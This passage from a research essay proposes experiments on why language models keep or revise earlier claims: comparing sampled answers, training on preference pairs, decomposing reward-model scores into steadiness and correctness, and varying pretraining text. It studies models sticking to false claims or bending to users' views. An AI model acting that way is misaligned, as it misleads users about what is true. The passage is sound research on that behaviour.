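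A better test would use answers the models gave themselves. Suppose a model answers "Yes" to a question in half of 1,000 runs with an identical prompt and "No" in the rest. Chance alone determines which runs contain each answer, like random assignment in a medical trial. Comparing the next answers in the two groups would therefore measure the effect of the first answer without inserting any text, which would meet Armstrong's concern that inserted answers are unnatural. The method works only for questions where the model's answer varies between runs. If the first reply also contains reasons, the comparison measures the effect of the answer and the reasons together.

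### Rewards for keeping and revising claims

Preference experiments should start from one base model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. Researchers would then train copies of it on different sets of paired replies. One set would favour keeping an earlier claim, another revising it, and a third whichever the user wants. In a fourth, used for comparison, the assistant would have made no earlier claim. Each set would include as many true claims as false ones, and researchers would repeat each run with several seeds.

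To test the persona explanation, researchers could train only on conversations about cooking and test only with questions about geography. If the assistant trained to revise its claims also becomes more willing to admit mistakes about geography, or more modest in general, it has probably learned something about its character. A change limited to cooking would suggest a narrower habit.

This experiment would show what rewards can do, but not what developers have rewarded. To learn that, researchers could examine reward models, also called preference models. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) provides a partial template by turning the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, along with a smaller one, into pairs of answers in which one is correct and the other shows the bias. Such pairs would not isolate consistency pressure, since a reward model might prefer a revised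 claim merely because it is correct.

Using equal numbers of true and false claims solves this. Suppose a reply earns s for keeping the earlier claim and c for being correct. Keeping a true claim is correct and revising it is not, so the difference in reward between keeping and revising is s + c. For a false claim, keeping earns s but loses c, so the difference is s − c. The average of the two differences is

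[(s + c) + (s − c)] / 2 = s.

As an invented example, if the differences were 1.1 for true claims and −0.5 for false ones, s would be 0.3 and c would be 0.8. This reward model would favor correctness more than steadiness, but it would still reward steadiness. If the two replies were otherwise equal, training with a penalty of β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of keeping a claim by exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20, under the formula used earlier for agreement.

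Each pair should appear in three versions: one where the user objects to the claim, one where the user has built on it and one where the user has no view. A reward for steadiness would make s positive in all three, whereas a reward for agreeableness would make its sign depend on the user's attitude. The replies also need to match in length, politeness and confidence, because an apology may lower a revised claim's score even if the reward model does not penalize revision itself.

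### Pretraining on authors who change their minds

Removing a habit is weak evidence about its cause. Gupta and colleagues subtracted each cue's direction from the tuned models' internal states, which corrected 7% to 20% of the errors the cues had caused. The directions therefore affect the answers, but the correction would work equally well whether pretraining or post-training had created them. The same caution applies to Tsui's fine-tuning on corrections.

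A stronger test would change the suspected cause from the beginning. Two models of the same size would go through the same pretraining, except that one would read more authors who change their minds. Suppose that ordinary authors repeat their first view with probability 0.905, as in the first example with two kinds of author, and that changeable authors are as likely to state one view as the other the next time they write. If 10% of authors are changeable, a pure predictor should repeat a view with probability

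0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86.

With 40% changeable authors, it should do so with probability 0.74. The shares are invented, but the imitation explanation gives this kind of prediction for any real collection, and researchers could check it against the amount of self-contradiction in the text.

The added authors should change their minds about true claims as often as about false ones, or the model might learn only to correct errors. Their roles also matter. If the customers in the text changed their minds and the experts rarely did, the persona explanation would predict little effect on an assistant that resembles the experts. Training a third model on text with the roles reversed would test this.

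Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining versions of one model on different text and then tuning them all in the same way, but rejected the idea as too costly. It is possible with small models, as Minder and colleagues showed by pretraining some around a chosen persona. Two small models could be pretrained on different text and then given identical post-training, including preference training. If they clearly differed in how often they stood by their earlier answers before post-training, but not afterward, post-training would have set the final level, whatever the models had learned from human authors.
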